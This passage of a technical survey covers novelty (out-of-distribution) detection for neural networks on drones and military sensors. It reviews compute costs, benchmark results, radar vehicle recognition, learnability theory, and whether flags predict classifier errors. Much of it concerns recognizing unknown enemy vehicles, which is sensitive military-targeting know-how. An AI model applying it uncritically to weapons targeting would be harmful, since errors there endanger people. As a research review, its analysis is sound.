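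Engineers can also shorten the list. Keeping 5,000 vectors cuts both memory and arithmetic by a factor of ten, and storing each number in one byte cuts memory by another factor of four, to 2.6 MB. But a random selection could drop the few images of a rarely seen friendly vehicle, and the detector would then flag that vehicle every time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, tested a similar reference list on text descriptions of scenes that robots might meet, and concluded that covering more kinds of familiar objects mattered more than the number of examples.

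### Measured autoencoders

In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) ran an autoencoder-based detector on a Jetson Nano. The detector uses only the encoder and flags images whose codes lie far from those of familiar images. They ran it on the Nano's CPU because another model may occupy the GPU on a real vehicle. The original encoder took 132 ms per image and used 12.4 MB of memory. A smaller encoder, with half as many neurons per layer and trained to imitate the original, took 54 ms and used 4.4 MB.

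At 30 frames a second, even the smaller encoder could check only every second frame. It also detected less well on simulated driving scenes, where AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for unfamiliar rain and from 88% to about 80% for unfamiliar backgrounds. For rain, this means the chance that a familiar image outscores an unfamiliar one rose from 3% to about 14%, although Rahiminasab and colleagues describe performance as preserved.

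Autoencoders for simpler data can be much faster. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an average run time of 5 ms on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older module that drew 8–12 W. The slowest run took 8.9 ms. A platform with a hard deadline has to allow time for the slowest run, but many papers report only the average.

### Sketching: an ensemble's information from one network

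Training fixes some combinations of a network's weights firmly and leaves others nearly free. Networks in an ensemble differ in the combinations that training leaves free, which is why they disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate this disagreement from a single trained network. Their method, SCOD, works as follows:

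1. Before deployment, engineers compute the gradient for each training image, which records how much a small change in each weight would change the output.
2. From these gradients they find the few directions, or combinations of weights, that most affect the outputs on training data.
3. On the platform, the detector computes the gradient for the new input and removes the part that lies along the stored directions. The squared length of the remainder is, roughly, the novelty score.

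Suppose a network has two weights and the stored direction is (1, 0). If a new input has gradient (3, 4), the gradient's squared length is 3² + 4² = 25. The stored direction accounts for 9 of this, so the score is the remaining 16. An input with gradient (5, 0) would score zero, because the training data already determined the output for inputs like it.

Step 2 is the difficult step. Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on TaxiNet, a Boeing network with 11.2 million weights that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. A table with an entry for every pair of weights would take up about 500 terabytes. Sketching avoids building this table by multiplying each image's contribution by random matrices and adding up the much smaller results. The computer can then recover the main directions approximately from the sum. This took less than 30 minutes for 30,000 images.

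TaxiNet had learned from simulated images of clear mornings, and the unfamiliar images showed clouds or later times of day:

| Method | Time per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet alone | 2.1 ms | – |
| SCOD | 18.1 ms | 0.995 |
| SCOD on the last layers only | 7.3 ms | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 30.8 ms | 1.000 |

Restricting SCOD to the last layers made it faster and slightly better at detection, probably because early layers respond to generic patterns that appear in most images. The ensemble of five networks took 14 times as long as the single network, more than the five times usually assumed.

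*Efficient out-of-distribution detection for reliable deployment of DNNs* (Sharma, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presented SCOD to space engineers as a method with low memory use and delay. But the times above come from a desktop graphics card, and a drone's module would probably be slower. Storing seven directions for all of TaxiNet's weights also takes about 313 MB, three times as much as the 50,000 reference vectors. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) stores the directions themselves in sketched form, which adds noise but fits more of them into the same memory. This improved detection at small memory budgets.

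SCOD's near-perfect results may not carry over to other tasks. When Sinha and colleagues applied it to a car's object detector in simulated driving, SCOD flagged only 40% of the unusual scenes, with a false alarm rate of 6%.

### Lower precision can move the scores

Engineers usually train networks with four-byte numbers and often convert these to two-byte or one-byte numbers before deployment, a step called quantization. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) measured a fruit detector on an Orin Nano Super. The original network took 29 ms per image and used about 0.25 joules above the module's idle consumption. With two-byte numbers and NVIDIA's TensorRT software, which optimizes a network for a particular processor, it took 6.2 ms and used 0.08 joules. One-byte numbers added almost no further speed. At 30 frames a second, each extra network of this size would draw about 2.5 W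 if optimized, compared with 7.7 W if not.

Storing a network's numbers in fewer bytes can improve or worsen novelty detection, depending on the network and how well engineers do the conversion. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested a language model's ability to detect unfamiliar text. Two-byte numbers barely affected the Mahalanobis score's performance, but one-byte numbers reduced it from 0.991 to 0.955, where 1 is perfect. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that a good one-byte conversion of vision-language models widened the gap between average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images from 1.29 to 1.53, while a poor one made the two groups overlap more.

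An autoencoder may also lose accuracy when its rounded outputs are converted back to compute the score. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) found a small loss with one-byte numbers and suggests that this conversion may contribute. A novelty score uses the exact values, so it tolerates less rounding than a classifier, which only needs the right class to come first.

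Conversion can also raise the false alarm rate without changing the AUROC. In the earlier example with 100 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images, suppose conversion raised every novelty score by one. The ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC of 0.90. But with the threshold still at 3, the detector would flag 25 familiar images instead of 5. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using scores from the converted network on the platform's own processor.

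### A fast detector and a slow model

A score that takes little compute can flag an unfamiliar object but can't show whether the object matters. A language model or vision-language model might be able to, but it is too slow to run on every frame. In a two-speed design, a fast detector checks every input and the slow model assesses only the inputs that the detector flags.

Sinha and colleagues built such a system, AESOP, for a delivery drone. An object detector lists the visible objects in words, and a small language model turns the list into a vector. These two steps took 53 ms in total on an AGX Orin. AESOP then scores how much the vector differs from stored vectors from normal flights. If the score is too high, a larger model in the cloud decides whether the drone should continue or divert. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground pushed the score too high, and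 the larger model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the system diverted the delivery drone.

The lightweight detector must rarely raise false alarms. In their text-based tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of familiar scenes. At ten checks a second, that rate would produce a false flag every two seconds on average, but the faster cloud model took 3.1 seconds to answer. The model would fall behind, or the drone would spend much of its flight waiting. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false flag every 100 seconds on average.

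The slow model can now run on the platform instead of in the cloud, which matters if the platform may lose its radio link. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) ran vision-language models on drones with an Orin NX. A model with 2 billion parameters took 0.032 seconds per token (a word or part of one), and one with 7 billion took 0.110 seconds. A 50-token answer would take about 1.6 seconds with the smaller model and 5.5 with the larger one, plus the time to process the image. Shorter answers and larger computing modules reduce this time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produced one to three sentences in 0.150–0.165 seconds on an AGX Orin.

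The smaller modules may not have enough memory. The drone-video system in *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026) needs about 9 GB, more than an Orin Nano has in total. These projects show that the models can run on board, but they tested only navigation and scene description, not whether the models can correctly judge an unfamiliar military vehicle.

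### When the slow answer comes too late

Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, calculate the longest tolerable delay as the distance a drone can stray and still recover, divided by its speed. Their simulated indoor drone could stray 2.5 meters and flew at 0.5 meters per second, so it could tolerate a 5-second delay. At 15 meters per second, the same margin would allow 0.17 seconds.

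The same 11-billion-parameter model then ran on two computers. On a desktop, it took 3.3 seconds to produce an answer, and the drone completed all of its missions. On a laptop with too little graphics memory, it took 31 seconds, and the drone completed 31% of its missions. A much smaller model took 2.4 seconds on the laptop, and the drone completed 80% of its missions. However, only 16.5% of the smaller model's answers were in the required format, and the controller discarded the rest. Much of that success probably came from the ordinary controller, which the smaller model did not delay.

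One remedy is to plan for the delay. AESOP's planner computes several escape routes that start the same way, so the drone can begin to slow down or descend before the slow model selects a recovery area. In 500 simulated scenarios with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the selected area. It succeeded in 23% of cases when the planner prepared escape routes but did not allow for the delay, and in 15% when planning began only after the danger was detected.

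The 100% result depends on the answer arriving within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed the cloud models, the faster one averaged 3.1 seconds and the more capable one 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 meters per second, the simulated drone would travel 47 meters in 18.9 seconds. The researchers leave open what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time.

A ship has an easier default, because it can often hold its position. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tell their vision-language model to do this when it is uncertain. In tests on 40 harbor scenes, some with artificially added fires or signs, they found little benefit in waiting for the slowest models. One model scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the hazard and took 5.7 seconds, while the best scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so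 its default has to be a maneuver such as circling.

A platform can also query slow models before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) query large models during normal flight for possible landing sites and likely dangers, then store the answers. These queries took 4 to 16 seconds each. After an alarm, their drone needed 0.011 seconds for a safety check and about 1.3 seconds to plan a route. The stored answers can go out of date, since a roof that was empty during the query may have people on it when the drone needs to land. The safety check can detect dangers near the route, but only of the kinds the large models predicted.

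## How often detectors catch unfamiliar inputs

Published detection rates range from almost 0% to 100%. They depend on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones, on the network that computes the features, and on the threshold. Most measurements come from ordinary photographs, and fewer come from radar and satellite images.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Researchers often compare detectors on OpenOOD, a public collection of datasets and test code for image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for about 40 methods. The largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. A detector has to distinguish photographs of things outside those classes from 45,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier did not train on.

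OpenOOD divides the unfamiliar images into near and far. In one of its smaller tests, the familiar classes are ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Pictures of other objects, such as apples and bottles, count as near, while handwritten digits and textures count as far. Judging nearness by subject was too difficult for ImageNet, which has 1,000 familiar classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how well the detectors of 2023 did on them. The near group, which those detectors found harder, contains NINCO, 5,879 hand-picked photographs, and SSB-hard, 49,000 photographs from 980 categories.

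With ResNet-50, a common network, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 76.0 out of 100 on the near images and 85.2 on the far ones. The best near result was 82.2, from ASH on a network trained with randomly altered images. ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing an energy-style score. For FPR95, OpenOOD treats the unfamiliar class as positive.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why near images are harder to detect. A near image activates the features typical of the predicted class much as a familiar image does, while a far image activates few of them. Shin and Kim add a score that measures how unusual the input is along only the 16 feature directions most active for the predicted class. Combining this score with an existing one improved near detection for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks, but the gains were modest. For ASH on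 an ordinary ResNet-50, near AUROC rose from 78.2 to 81.3, still slightly below the best result of 2023.

Shin and Kim's results also show that a score that works well on one network can fail on another. ASH reached a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7 on ResNet-50, but 51.6 on one transformer network and 44.6 on another, when random guessing would give 50.

### Current results on photographs

Larger networks have improved detection more than new scoring methods have. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a network with 305 million parameters, and reported the best detector for each test set. It treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so 100% minus its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

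| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | AUROC | FPR95 (familiar class positive) | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 99.8 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 98.8 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Textures | Far | 94.1 | 21.2% | 78.8% |
| NINCO | Near | 96.7 | 16.9% | 83.1% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 92.7 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not in OpenOOD | 84.2 | 65.0% | 35.0% |

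These figures are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. First, the best detector differed between test sets, and an engineer in the field would have to choose one without knowing which would perform best. Second, EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied SSB-hard's categories, so its training data probably included labeled images of many of the "unfamiliar" classes. A drone's network would not have trained on images of a vehicle that an enemy has kept hidden.

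The last row gives results on a new and much harder test. Annotators who rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and kept 655 that show an identifiable object outside all 1,000 classes. People had mistaken every one of these objects for a familiar class, so almost all of them resemble one. For example, the original labelers had classed a Denison barb, a small fish, as an electric ray. EVA02-L missed 65% of the objects, and the best of the eight ordinary classifiers missed 64.4%.

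Vision-language models with negative labels did better if the labels were close enough to the familiar classes. With general dictionary words chosen to be far from those classes, eight such models accepted an average of 74.6% of the look-alikes. With near relatives of each familiar class, generated by a language model, they accepted 58.6%. When the list contained the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model accepted only 6.0%. All these figures are FPR95 with the familiar class as positive. The features could separate the objects, but the earlier lists lacked the right names. A military user could list known foreign vehicles that are missing from the training data, though this would not help with a type nobody has named.

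Average scores can hide how hard it is to detect unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.994 over nine pairs of image datasets, using a Mahalanobis score on features from DINOv3, a large pretrained network. Five of the nine pairs scored a perfect 1.000, so the average gives little information about look-alikes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) shows the difference more clearly. It reports that a vision-language detector scored 96.7 out of 100 on textures, but 84.2 on NINCO, whose images are more like the familiar ones.

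### What distorts the figures

Some test sets contain errors that make detectors look worse than they are. Several popular "unfamiliar" sets include photographs of ImageNet classes, so the benchmark counts a correct acceptance of those photographs as a miss. Other sets make detectors look better than they are because their images contain obvious artifacts, which a detector can pick up without recognizing anything about the objects. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older datasets for this reason and found that several recent papers still used such data.

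When engineers fit a detector to examples of unfamiliar images, they usually fit it on one half of a dataset and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, argue that this test catches a detector that has memorized images but not one that has learned to recognize the dataset. They compared it with a stricter test, in which they trained the detector on several unfamiliar datasets and tested it on another.

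A simple linear detector fitted to all the features did much worse under the stricter test than under the usual one. Its AUROC fell from 98.9 to 91.7 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it fell from 94.5 to 74.7, while a score fitted to no unfamiliar images reached 80.8. The equivalent failure on radar would be a detector that learns the speckle of one sensor and appears to recognize new vehicles.

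Researchers once commonly tuned detectors on the test images, and Zhang and colleagues list four earlier papers that did so. OpenOOD now supplies separate validation images from categories that do not appear in the tests. This seems to be enough for simple detectors, since Lee and Kang found no inflated results when designers set a detector's only constant on such a validation set. In radar work, Lee and Kim write that designers generally tune the threshold on a few test samples, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as more new targets appear.

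Retraining the same network also changes the result. In OpenOOD's test with ten familiar classes, the near AUROC of the softmax baseline had a standard deviation of 0.25 points over three training runs, compared with 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis score. For OpenGAN, which trains an extra network to recognize unfamiliar features, the far AUROC averaged 54.6 with a standard deviation of 15.5. Researchers who train each network only once can easily report a gain of a point or two that another run would reverse.

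Most benchmarks also show familiar classes only as they usually look. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes, the softmax baseline's near AUROC fell from 76.0 to 60.8, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. The detectors react to changes in appearance as well as to new classes, so one with good benchmark results could flag many familiar vehicles after a snowfall.

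The usual figures for object detectors leave out images in which the detector draws no box. In Montoya and colleagues' test, these made up 59% of one unfamiliar set. If a novelty score caught 80% of the unknown objects in the other 41%, the system would flag something in only 33% of all the images, but the usual figure would be 80%.

### Radar images of vehicles

Radar researchers took up outlier exposure early. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) added an adversarial step, which alters each outlier to make it harder for the network and then trains the network to be unsure about the altered version. They tested the method on SAMPLE, a dataset of paired real and simulated radar images of vehicles, and in key settings it nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline. Even so, a rise from 30% to 60%,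 for example, would leave four in ten unknown vehicles undetected.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that keeps learning in the field by collecting a small library of samples from its surroundings and updating itself with them. On satellite photographs and radar images, tens or hundreds of samples greatly improved the detection of difficult unfamiliar inputs. The rules for adding and removing samples and the speed of learning were critical. This approach suits a unit that stays in one area, but it can't help with the first appearance of a new vehicle.

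Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, measured detection at several levels of difficulty. In each of 250 runs, a classifier learned seven of the ten MSTAR vehicles, chosen at random, and the other three served as unfamiliar. The outliers for training were about 100,000 radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing an MSTAR vehicle. With 25 training images per vehicle, the AUROC was:

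| Unfamiliar images | Trained without outliers | Trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |

When trained without outliers, the detector rated random noise as more familiar than a real vehicle in almost four out of five comparisons. Training with outliers almost eliminated this error but raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles by only 2.3 points. Training on ships as outliers probably helped the network learn what a vehicle does not look like on radar, but not much about how vehicles differ from each other. The number of training images mattered more. With one image per vehicle, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was just 56.0.

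The same detector could not reliably tell a new vehicle from a familiar one seen at a new angle. Inkawhich trained the network on images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees, then tested it on familiar vehicles at 30 degrees. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of vehicles left out of training. A threshold strict enough to catch the new vehicles would also flag most of the familiar ones at 30 degrees, and a looser one would miss many new vehicles. This may limit the detector's use on a drone, whose viewing angle changes constantly, more than its AUROC of 84.0 does.

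Lee and Kim tested detectors on MSTAR, training on a quarter of the available images and changing which vehicles the network knew. A plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.91 when the network was trained on one set of five vehicles, but 0.45 when it was trained on the other five. Their own method, which feeds differences between feature vectors to the detector, scored 0.87 and 0.63 respectively. Doing slightly worse in the easy case and better in the hard one is a reasonable trade when operators cannot know which case a platform will face.

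They also kept the same five vehicles and varied the amount of training data. Each class's threshold was the score of its most unusual training image, and the detector flagged an input only if it exceeded the threshold for every class. These are the results for their method with the Mahalanobis score:

| Training images | AUROC | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.97 | 1% | 17% |
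| 893 | 0.97 | 2% | 49% |
| 448 | 0.87 | 12% | 89% |
| 180 | 0.84 | 97% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.70 | 3% | 6% |

The detector with the best AUROC caught 17% of the unknown vehicles because Lee and Kim's rule, which used only familiar images, set the threshold in the wrong place. With 180 training images, the detector flagged nearly everything. An AUROC of 0.97 shows that a good threshold exists.

Other detectors fit Gaussian mixture models to the intermediate outputs of a recognition network. These models describe the familiar features as a sum of several bell curves, so they can represent a class that forms more than one cluster, as a vehicle seen from the front and from the side might. The SAMPLE+ dataset is used to test detectors on two tasks, rejecting clutter and rejecting look-alike vehicles, called confusers. Pipelines that use mixture models have beaten the baseline on SAMPLE+ by more than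 10 percentage points without fitting on any unfamiliar images, so Lee and Kang's objection to fitting on outliers does not apply to that gain.

### Ships, and the limits of the data

At sea, an unfamiliar input is often anything other than open water or a known ship. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, classified ships against clutter in satellite photographs. In their tests, two forms of binary classifier identified unknown images better than OpenMax, an older method that adds an "unknown" output based on the distance to each class's center.

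*GEPC* (2026) treats patches of empty sea in radar images as familiar and patches with a ship as unfamiliar. Its detector uses a generative network that was not trained on radar images. Like Rouzoumka and colleagues' autoencoder, it finds ships but does not show whether a ship's type is new. Recognizing a new type is harder, as Awais and colleagues' tanker results showed. One of the paper's two tests takes the sea from one dataset and the ships from another, so a detector could do well by detecting the change of dataset. The other test takes both from the same dataset and is more informative.

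The public radar data are small and old. Researchers were already running standard experiments on MSTAR in 1998. Lee and Kim's version has 3,671 training images and 3,502 test images of ten vehicles, whereas a single OpenOOD test uses 45,000 familiar photographs. With so few vehicle types, a result depends heavily on which ones the researchers hold out. Lee and Kim describe attempts to apply these detection methods to SAR images as "highly limited". The studies above cover only radar images and satellite photographs, so their figures may not hold for infrared cameras, sonar or drone video.

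Few results on fielded military systems have been published. The military-sensor figures here come from stored datasets, and the DARPA-funded trials used test platforms. These figures also measure only whether a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs, while Rainey and colleagues examined how a detector's flags relate to a model's accuracy. An opponent may also be able to defeat a detector by altering an object or image so that it scores as familiar.

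### When detection can be learned at all

A detector learns only from familiar examples, so it needs some assumption about where unfamiliar inputs can lie. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the field, a detector's expected error is

(1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

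Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, almost always gets this error close to the lowest possible value. In the stronger, "uniform" version of this definition, engineers can also know in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
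| They are also more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| They never overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| They never overlap, and any blend of two familiar inputs is familiar | No, with two or more features | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a continuous density | Yes | No |

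The first row is surprising. Even if launchers and trucks never produce the same features, a finite set of truck images leaves gaps, and the learner cannot determine whether a gap contains more trucks or a few launchers. Earlier theory showed this for restricted kinds of detector, and Garov and Chaudhuri proved it for any detector.

A detector can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two are always more than a known distance apart. Suppose that familiar inputs have one feature with values between 0 and 1, and that every unfamiliar input lies more than 0.1 away from all of them. A detector that accepts an input if and only if a training example lies within 0.1 of it will never accept an unfamiliar input. Once each tenth of the range contains a training example, it will also accept every familiar input. This rule is the nearest-neighbor score with k = 1 and a threshold of 0.1.

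The number of examples a detector needs can grow quickly with the number of features. Six features with ten steps each make a million cells, although the detector needs examples only in the cells that familiar inputs occupy. Nobody can state the required number in advance without knowing how far the familiar inputs extend.

Each of these assumptions is harder to satisfy on an open battlefield. The fixed distance has to hold in the features the network computes, and a network trained to separate ten vehicles may give a launcher on a truck chassis almost the same features as the truck. An enemy also has reasons to make its vehicles resemble others. The blending assumption is doubtful for images, because the average of a tank's front and side views is not a picture of a tank. Smoothness is more plausible, since small changes in angle or light usually change an image gradually, but the guarantee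 requires a known limit on how fast the density can change.

The theory also assumes that familiar inputs in the field come from the same distribution as the training examples. Covariate shift violates that assumption even when no new vehicle appears. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can measure that gap for the unfamiliar vehicles in their test set, but not for a vehicle they have no images of.

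## Whether a flag means the model is wrong

A safeguard should catch wrong outputs, but a novelty detector only looks for unfamiliar inputs. A vehicle classifier can be right or wrong about either kind of input:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A truck seen from a usual angle, labeled "truck" | A tank seen from a usual angle, labeled "howitzer" because of its long barrel |
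| Unfamiliar input | A tank with a new anti-drone cage, labeled "tank" | A missile launcher missing from the training data, labeled "truck" |

A perfect novelty detector would flag only the caged tank and the launcher. Flagging the launcher would prevent a mistake, but flagging the caged tank would discard a correct answer. The detector also would not warn about the tank that the model labeled as a howitzer.

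In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) calculated how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They simulated the detector using test labels that identify the unfamiliar images. Their tests paired two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar photographs. When the photographs showed new classes, every flag marked an error because the network had no correct label to give. But in at least half of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images.

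The share of missed errors could be much higher in the field, where new vehicles may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show new vehicles, and the model mislabels 10% of the other 950. It then makes 50 errors on new vehicles and 95 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would miss 95 of the 145 errors, or 66%.

Under covariate shift, flagging inputs rejects correct answers as well as errors. When photographs were brightened by a factor of 2, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Flagging every brightened photograph would therefore reject about four correct answers for each error caught.

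Guérin and colleagues also found that the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the related criticism that researchers say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes but test their detectors on an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Flags and accuracy on radar images

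Rainey and colleagues tested the link between flags and errors on military sensor data. They trained 50 copies of a small image network, ResNet-20, to recognize ten vehicles in simulated radar images. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. They added heavy artificial noise to the training images because it raised accuracy on a validation set of real radar images from 11–26% to 73–92%.

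The detector used the nearest-neighbor score, with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on noisy simulated images. Rainey and colleagues then looked closely at four of the 50 networks, from the least accurate on the validation images (A) to the most accurate (D):

| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
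| Real, elevation 13.5–17.5 degrees | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, elevation about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector also flagged every photograph of small objects and every image of pure noise. None of the ten labels would be correct for any of these images.

The noise-free simulated images are the clearest case of flags without errors. They differ from the noisy training images, so it was correct to flag them as novel, but the networks labeled nearly all of them correctly. The real images at low elevation drew fewer flags but produced more errors, so the flag rate would have been a misleading measure of error here.

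Flag rates were also a poor guide to which network was more accurate. On the low-elevation real images, the detector flagged 30% for network A and 32% for network D, but network A was 69% accurate and network D was 87% accurate. On the 30-degree images, network D had the most flags of the four networks and also the highest accuracy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot serve as a proxy for a model's performance.

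Their results also contain evidence in favor of flags. Among the low-elevation real images, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. The last column follows from the published counts:

| Network | Accuracy on unflagged images | Accuracy on flagged images | Share of all errors that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.3% | 52.2% | 47% |
| B | 84.7% | 68.6% | 47% |
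| C | 82.8% | 72.3% | 23% |
| D | 91.7% | 77.8% | 56% |

Network D mislabeled 96 of its 432 flagged images and 76 of its 913 unflagged ones, so flagged images were 2.7 times as likely to be mislabeled. For the other three networks, the ratio was between 1.6 and 2.1. A flag is therefore evidence of an error but far from proof. Even for network D, 78% of flagged images were labeled correctly, and 44% of mislabeled images had no flag.

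The same pattern held for the noisy simulated images, where the networks labeled 69–83% of the few flagged images correctly and 94–96% of the rest. On the noise-free images, the difference was small for three networks, while network B was more accurate on flagged images (92%) than on unflagged ones (83%). At 30 degrees, each network had only 5 to 21 unflagged images, too few for a useful comparison.

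Rainey and colleagues also checked whether, among all 50 copies of the network, those that flagged fewer images were more accurate. For the low-elevation real images, the correlation between the share of unflagged images and accuracy was statistically significant (0.36, p = 0.01), but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations for the other three sets were not significant (0.26 on noise-free images, −0.13 on noisy ones and 0.02 at 30 degrees).

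These correlations compare networks, whereas the table above compares images within one network. Both results can hold, because flagged images can be riskier for a given network even if the total number of flags is a poor guide to how good that network is. An operator looking at a single flag needs the comparison within one network, where the evidence is moderately favorable. However, that evidence comes from one detector and ten vehicles, and the researchers used some of the same real images to choose the noise level.

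### The "wrong question" argument

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier are poorly suited even to recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Their test with dogs showed that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate the known classes. Neither its uncertainty nor its feature distances measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. That probability depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and the training data contain no information about the numerator.

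Even a better distance formula would leave some errors, because some familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features. Li and colleagues estimated the minimum error by training a simple classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which no fielded detector could do. Scores based on logits also did badly. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

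This is a strong argument against relying on a classifier to recognize new vehicle types. It is a weaker argument against using the same scores to catch errors, because catching errors doesn't require knowing which distribution an input came from. In one example, Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs. The uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the new pairs, which counts as a failure of novelty detection. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence may have been justified for many of those pairs.

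*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) compares the best possible rules for catching errors on familiar inputs and for catching unfamiliar inputs. The first rejects an input if the probability of its most likely class, max P(y | x), is low. The second rejects an input if the ratio p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) is low.

Suppose a feature averages −2 for tanks and 2 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1, and launchers, which are not in the training data, average 8. A reading of 0 is equally likely to come from a tank or a truck, so the error rule rejects it. The novelty rule accepts it, because a launcher would almost never produce that reading. At a reading of 8, the classifier gives "truck" a probability close to 1, so the error rule accepts the input and the novelty rule rejects it. A platform that needs to catch both cases has to measure both the chance of error and novelty.

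This suggests that novelty scores can be defended as a supplement to confidence. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) apply two thresholds in turn, first rejecting inputs that look unfamiliar, then rejecting familiar-looking inputs whose top softmax probability is too low. On ImageNet, they measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every level of acceptance, and counted any accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Adding a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar.

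Those figures are a best case, since the calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of acceptance. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, choosing the thresholds with one unfamiliar dataset and applying them to another. They measured F1, which is high only if most accepted answers are correct and most familiar images get a correct, accepted answer. Using confidence and novelty together gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for novelty alone. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given the pair 31.9, so the thresholds worked much less well when the unfamiliar data changed.

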